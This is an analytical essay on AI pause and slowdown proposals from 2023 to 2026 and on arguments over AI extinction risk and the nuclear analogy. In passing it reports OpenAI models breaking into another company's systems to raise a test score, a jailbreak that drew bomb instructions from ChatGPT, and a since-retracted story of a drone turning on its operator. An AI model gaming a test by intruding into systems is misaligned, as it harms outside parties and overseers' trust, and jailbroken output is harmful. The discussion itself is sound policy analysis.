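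Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. They contacted only signatories, mostly early ones, and about three-quarters of their emails led to no contribution. They did most of their interviews in late April and May, when the letter was already famous and no lab had stopped, so some participants may have remembered their hopes as more modest than they had been. We can't infer from the paper what most of the letter's tens of thousands of supporters thought. But it shows that a signature wasn't good evidence of belief in the pause, even among experts the institute had approached personally.

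Alexander went further in *Pause For Thought*, calling the letter such a watered-down compromise "that nobody really supported it". The interviews don't support his claim. Many participants sincerely liked the idea of a pause but doubted that it would happen, and Reiner called stepping back for a while "a particularly wise decision".

Bengio, one of the letter's best-known signatories, was also realistic about the tech giants. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that "even if the hope is slim", it was worth starting a discussion with society as a whole.

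### No lab stopped in 2023

None of the major labs paused in response to the letter. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who organized it as president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected them to. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped by competition, and "no company can pause alone". Meanwhile, companies and consumers had adopted AI faster, Reed Albergotti noted in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023).

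Tegmark still considered the letter a success. He said it had made worry about AI socially acceptable, and he pointed to US Senate hearings and the British government's plans for a global AI safety summit. As the organizer, he had reason to see it that way, and ChatGPT's popularity would have drawn politicians' attention without any letter. But most of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec had signed to start a debate, and they got one, which fits his account.

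He had also moved closer to Piper on how a pause should come about. He said companies should have to meet agreed safety standards before making more powerful models, and that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause". That kind of pause has a purpose, and companies have to meet the standards to end it rather than just wait for a set date.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By 2026, the companies' employees were saying much the same about competition. In their July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support work on "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), Alina Maria Stan reported 1,134 signatories on the day of the petition's release, and the number later reached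 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

This request is closer to Piper's position than to the pause letter, because it puts the ability to stop ahead of the decision to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, a benefit Piper had hoped for from the 2023 letter. But after three years of public discussion, the employees wrote that the world still lacked the tools to set a deliberate pace.

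Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone turned out to be too strong, at least for short pauses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. Anthropic then announced temporary changes to its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) this was a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies. He also wanted them to use the extra time to install serious controls, which he said still seemed to be missing. Piper had also asked in 2023 how labs would use a pause.

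On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies and governments work together on safety standards, and coordinating internationally. None of these would slow development much on its own, as Tom McKay noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (2026). Amodei also listed possible international agreements in order of difficulty, from a ban on uses such as bioweapons to a full pause. McKay reports that Amodei supported a full pause agreed between governments but thought it quite unlikely.

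Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely, though he still wanted them to slow down.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Amodei published that essay on 30 November, as Avery Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No safety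 incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low (Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

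Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei suggested that legislators require 60 to 90 days. Dewi Gould and J Bostock tested such waiting periods with the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The table combines their results for artificial superintelligence (ASI) with Lifland's medians for two earlier milestones.

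| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures assume that companies repeat the waiting period as models improve, whereas Anthropic's training delay happens once. They come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that what a company stops matters more than how long it stops. Two weeks without a new model's help in research, repeated for each new model, could delay AI more than a single six-week wait for a training run. Gould and Bostock point out that even the longer waiting period falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain.

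Like the training delay, the institute's 2023 proposal would have stopped only the largest training runs, and the institute said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. Research that continues during a pause can make up some of the lost time, so Lifland's estimate is a reason to doubt any pause that covers training alone.

Multiplying two or three days by four, for a gain of less than two weeks, is not a reliable way to estimate what a six-month pause would have gained in 2023. Only one company stopped in 2026, and its competitors could keep going, whereas the pause letter called on every lab to stop. That would have prevented rivals from training larger models in the meantime and given the labs time to write common standards. AI also played a much smaller part in AI research in 2023, so existing models could have done less to make up for a missed training run. A coordinated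 pause might therefore have been more effective, but nobody has tried one, and overhang or a rush by smaller labs could have canceled some of the gain.

A delay can also be useful even if it doesn't postpone dangerous AI by much. Anthropic said it wanted to improve security and alignment, so it is fairer to judge the delay by the results of that work than by the number of days gained. Outsiders will need evidence of those results to tell whether the company used the time well.

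Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not just a delay at one company, and that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US sought an agreement with China. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also called for a pause that November, until alignment and security were in a much better state. He thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

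Christiano was asking for something very close to the open-ended pause at the brink that Piper had described in 2023. Amodei called the same period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and chose to keep building at a slower pace. Tests of dangerous capabilities were supposed to help settle such disagreements, but Lifland expects that, given the current state of the science, decisions to block a model will remain contested judgment calls.

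## The extinction statement, the nuclear comparison and the charge of panic

The pause letter proposed a policy, which Piper could judge by what it would achieve. The extinction statement only compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so Vox's writers had to consider whether AI belongs on a list with them. In early June 2023, just after the statement's release, a story spread about an Air Force drone that had supposedly turned on its operator in a simulation. Vox ran a version of it, but the simulation had never happened. On 29 June, Matthews (2023), in *AI is supposedly the new nuclear weapons*, quoted the statement as an explicit example of the nuclear analogy, went through the analogy point by point and called it "crude at best".

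### How AI resembles the bomb

One similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is how fast they developed. In December 1938, two German chemists bombarded uranium with neutrons and got a result they couldn't explain, which turned out to be fission. Less than seven years and 67 million hours of labor later, the US military tested an atomic bomb. Matthews thought that deep learning, the method behind GPT-4, might come close to that pace. Deep learning took off around 2009, when researchers realized that graphics chips could train neural networks much more efficiently than ordinary processors.

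He also wrote that a model's error falls exponentially as the model grows, and cited a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu. The Baidu team found a power law, under which each doubling of the training data cuts the error by about the same fraction. This is slower than exponential improvement. Steady gains from scale alone therefore require ever larger amounts of data and computing power, which governments can monitor.

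Both technologies could also do enormous harm. Matthews described a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which researchers linked language models into a system that could work out how to make chlorine gas and instruct a remotely operated laboratory to produce it. The system seemed able to make nerve agents too, and was stopped only by safety controls that a developer could easily switch off. Matthews feared that lone killers who now use guns might one day use bioweapons and kill thousands or even millions.

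He then asked whether this would be as bad as nuclear weapons, and answered, "Probably not." He thought harm on that scale would require an AI to take over, a scenario that was much harder to reason about and would need systems far more powerful than any that existed. His view is compatible with the statement, since a speculative danger like a takeover can still deserve priority if it is bad enough, but he was more cautious than the press release that put AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

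In July the film *Oppenheimer* brought the comparison back into the news. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), an interview published on 24 July, Matthews pointed out that people now see nuclear weapons as wholly bad, but fission at first looked like "a double-edged sword" because it also promised a new source of power. AI also promises a lot of good, which makes people reluctant to restrict it.

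Matthews thought perhaps the most important parallel was that the people building the technology feared it. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic went into AI because they thought it could be very dangerous. In his view, much of the self-doubt among the Manhattan Project scientists who built the atomic bomb came later, after the US had used it on Japan rather than on Nazi Germany, whereas AI researchers were worrying as they built. On a visit to Anthropic, he had seen a history of the bomb on a coffee table and an Oppenheimer sticker on an employee's laptop.

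When people fear the technology they are building, that is a good reason to listen to them, but the atomic physicists and the AI developers had different grounds for their fear. The physicists who argued in 1945 over using the bomb understood fission, and a test that July proved that a device would work. Matthews told Marketplace that for very advanced AI "we mostly have theory without a lot of evidence".

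### What the comparison implies for control

The most practical part of Matthews's article compares computer chips with uranium. A uranium bomb needs a rare form of the element, and in 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr said that nobody could separate enough of it without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The Manhattan Project did something close to that, with 130,000 workers at its peak. Production on that scale is hard to hide, so arms inspectors know what to look for. The largest AI models need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and only a few plants make them. Governments could track the buyers and require chips to log some of the training done on them. Matthews expected this to be harder than tracking uranium, because it would need cooperation between many countries, including China and Taiwan, and because Silicon Valley would resist.

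The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, was more pessimistic. Governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge behind advanced AI. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. The magazine added that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had repeatedly found ways around American export controls. These facts make control harder but not hopeless. Governments regulate many things they don't build, such as medicines and aircraft, and a few companies with huge chip orders are easier to watch than thousands of small ones.

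Copying is a bigger problem. Hobbyists can't build a working nuclear bomb even with everything physicists have published since 1945, and Matthews cites an estimate that North Korea spent $589 million on nuclear weapons in 2022 alone. By contrast, the developers of the chatbot Vicuna said that training it cost $300. They started with LLaMA, a Meta language model whose details had leaked, and trained it further on about 70,000 conversations people had had with ChatGPT. They said the result rivaled ChatGPT.

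Vicuna was cheap because other companies had already paid for the expensive part. Chip tracking might have stopped someone from training the original model, but it could do little once the model had leaked. A system modeled on uranium controls would therefore also need safeguards against the theft of finished models and rules on which ones developers may release.

Matthews's firmest conclusion was that a ban on advanced AI was "clearly not viable," because AI has so many uses. Nuclear fission changed warfare and supplies about 4 percent of the world's energy, but he expected AI to be a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes how people work in almost every industry. He told Marketplace that the more useful a technology is, the less people will want to restrict it.

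This is a strong argument against banning AI but a much weaker one against limiting the next generation of models. People who already use a chatbot for legal drafting would keep it if governments stopped companies from training a more powerful one. They would lose the improvements, which may be worth a great deal, but not the technology itself. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* uses the general-purpose argument more broadly. It warns that the nuclear analogy raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading and overemphasizes weapons at the expense of economic uses.

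Matthews also took a lesson from Bohr about openness. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb, because he thought Stalin would distrust them if he learned of it from spies, and an arms race might follow. Churchill thought the idea absurd, and the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret. The arms race came much as Bohr had predicted. Matthews wanted countries to share information about who buys which processors and who trains what kinds of models, and to build chips that let them check on each other. He didn't conclude that companies should publish their models for anyone to use.

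Secrecy failed to prevent a nuclear arms race, but candor might have failed too, since Stalin might have built a bomb just as fast after a frank conversation. Matthews's proposal is stronger than Bohr's in one respect, because it includes a way to check what the other side says. Hendrycks said in the Center for AI Safety's press release that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. Bohr's failure suggests that such conversations achieve little unless political leaders are willing to act on them.

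Matthews thought glib claims that AI is like nuclear weapons were probably a waste of time, but that narrower comparisons, such as between the two arms races, could be useful. He admitted that the analogy is tempting partly because writers know so much about the history of the bomb and so little about the future of AI. The analogy also doesn't favor one policy. He supported broad international cooperation, but noted that some policy experts were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI, which would mean racing.

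### The guest essay on panic

Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy specialist, and Matt Korda, who studies nuclear weapons, attacked the comparison much more sharply in a guest essay for Vox, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*. The essay opens with the story of an autonomous drone that identified its human operator as an obstacle to its mission and tried to kill the operator. It notes that Vox was among the outlets that had reported the story, which seemed to confirm everything that prominent people had been warning about.

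The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who had described the scenario at a conference. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, reports that Hamilton later said he "misspoke" and that the scenario was a thought experiment. He still considered it possible, but said the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way.

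Kaushik and Korda saw the episode as an example of how demand for frightening stories produces misinformation. They complained that scientists they deeply admired kept appearing in news alerts for remarks that "vaguely liken AI to nuclear weapons" or compare misaligned AI to pandemics. They accepted that these experts might be right about the medium to long term, but argued that constant alarm makes it harder to write good policy for either present or catastrophic risks.

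They take catastrophic misuse seriously themselves. One of them had tricked ChatGPT into giving precise instructions for making a fertilizer bomb and turning it into a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. This example is much more useful to a regulator than a general comparison with nuclear war because it identifies a specific model, how it failed and a company that can fix it.

The essay bases its main argument about regulation on the different uses of the two technologies. Nuclear weapons have no use except to cause or threaten destruction, and only states can use them. AI includes social media algorithms and medical diagnostics, and private citizens can use it with relative ease. Kaushik and Korda describe two approaches to nuclear risk, one that seeks to eliminate the weapons and one that regulates them step by step. Unlike eliminating nuclear weapons, eliminating AI would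 also mean giving up useful tools such as medical diagnostics. They fear "simplistic solutions" that would stifle AI's potential, and want nuanced rules based on sober scrutiny.

The essay is right about the drone story, and Vox deserves credit for publishing a criticism of its own reporting. But a false story doesn't weaken the evidence for misalignment that researchers had collected elsewhere, such as the dozens of documented cases Samuel had cited in March. By 2026, a real and more serious case had also occurred, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems to improve their score on a test.

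Their prediction about policy has been less accurate so far. They worried that panic would lead to crude rules, but the main slowdown proposals of 2026 relied on outside evaluators, safety standards and tools for pacing research, and Amodei explicitly rejected a stop. Those proposals resemble step-by-step regulation more than elimination. The extinction statement proposed no rules, so readers could take it as support for either approach.

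*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's center for international security, makes a related criticism. It argues that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter, the long cooling of the climate that could follow a nuclear war, as a better comparison. Someone who expects a single explosion may overlook damage that builds up gradually. But the statement's wording covers slow disasters as well as sudden ones, and its other example is a pandemic, which spreads over months.

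### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Other critics thought the statement drew attention to the wrong problems. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On the day the statement was released, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

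Piper had written about this division the year before, in Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. She argued that both kinds of danger come from handing decisions to systems that people don't fully understand and can't always audit, and that lawmakers don't know how to regulate. In 2022 those systems were still "stupid", in her word, so they mostly did harm by repeating the biases in their data or by helping people who meant to misuse them. The damage was limited because the systems had a poor understanding of the world and little access to the machinery that runs it. But some teams were working to improve that understanding, and others were trying to build AI-powered drones, bombs and factories.

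If Piper is right, better auditing would help with both problems. An auditor who can find out why a system rejects women's job applications has made some progress toward finding out what a more powerful system is trying to do. Her argument applies best to bias and least to some of Bender's other complaints, because a company can understand its model perfectly and still train it on other people's work without permission or use too much electricity.

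Even where the cause is the same, the two groups may compete for money and political attention. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that the choice is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He listed bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization among the urgent risks. His reply rebuts the idea that concern about extinction logically excludes concern about bias, but it doesn't address Bender's accusation that companies were using one concern to avoid the other. A good test of her charge is whether a company that warns about extinction also accepts rules on the harms its products already cause.

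John Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor in chief, defended putting existential risks first. He had said in 2022 that without attention to those risks, there won't be a civilization in which the other issues can play out. The argument is persuasive when the existential danger is well established, as with nuclear war, but the two sides disagree about whether AI poses such a danger. Mecklin himself told the Columbia Journalism Review that experts differed significantly on whether a machine superintelligence would ever exist. He still thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing AI.

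### What company heads stood to gain

Many people were suspicious because Altman and other company heads had signed the statement. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) compares this with how social media companies such as Facebook asked for regulation and were then included when lawmakers wrote it. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the newspaper, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power is good marketing for someone in Altman's position.

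The nuclear comparison can flatter a company. Altman once told the New York Times that the Manhattan Project was "on the scale of OpenAI" and had the level of ambition his company aspired to.

Matthews had heard the marketing theory from several people, one of whom compared the statement to a man boasting that his hot rod is far too fast and dangerous for you. Matthews told Marketplace that he found the theory far-fetched, because Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's Rohin Shah had gone into AI partly out of concern about its dangers and had written about them for years. They would have had to begin the deception long before they had a product to sell. He accepted that they might be mistaken, but found it harder to believe that they were insincere.

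His reply answers Merchant's charge well but not Kantrowitz's, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules that a large company can afford and a small one can't. Matthews was also vouching for the head of Anthropic, in which one of Future Perfect's funders had invested, though his evidence is on the public record.

Many signatories had no company to promote. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers, and the list included more than a hundred professors of AI. Meta's leaders, who could also have benefited from the publicity, didn't sign. The executives' motives are a good reason to examine any rules they propose, but are weak evidence of whether AI could kill everyone.

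### A warning without a route

Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist, raised a more basic objection, that the statement doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction. Readers know how a nuclear war would kill people, and they have lived through a pandemic. Without a similar account of the danger from AI, they can't check how likely it is or decide what would prevent it.

The omission was partly deliberate, because the center wanted signatures from experts who disagreed on specifics. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks separately emailed CBS a list of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-designed bioweapons. The center's own list of eight kinds of risk includes chemical weapons, personalized disinformation, complete human dependence on machines, and AI systems escaping human control.

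These lists answer Cristianini only in part. Disinformation could badly damage a democracy without causing human extinction. A bioweapon is closer to being a route to extinction, but someone still has to explain how it would reach isolated populations and why no defense would work. Alignment researchers worry most about loss of control, which has the least evidence behind it.

People who fear a takeover sometimes reply that nobody can describe it in advance, just as a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The reply has some merit, because a more intelligent opponent might well find a plan that people haven't thought of. But the beginner's confidence comes from grandmasters' long record of beating beginners, and no AI has such a record against humanity. Cristianini's objection therefore doesn't refute the statement, but it means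 that a reader who accepts the ranking relies heavily on the signatories' judgment.

AI could also worsen another danger on the list, nuclear war. Mecklin said the Bulletin's experts discuss one such overlap, the automation of weapons and of the systems that command them. In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a journalist who asked roughly a dozen nuclear experts how the two technologies were coming together found their answers "not comforting". A government could cause a catastrophe this way without a superintelligence, by trusting a faulty system with a decision about nuclear weapons.

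### How far the worry has spread

The public now shares much of the signatories' concern. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data (2026) reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Both polls found a clear majority, but they asked different questions, so the 12-point gap doesn't measure a change in opinion.

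Such majorities matter politically, because a government that wants to regulate AI can expect support. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both reasonably answer that they are very concerned. A question about concern also doesn't cover whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, so the answers can't confirm the statement's ranking.

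Most respondents also have no independent knowledge of the danger. They learn about it from experts, company heads and news reports, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what those sources provide. Some of the reports are wrong, as the drone story was. AI wouldn't become any safer if a majority of Americans stopped worrying about it. Researchers can learn more about the risk by testing whether models pursue aims that their developers didn't intend, and whether they hide those aims when someone is watching.
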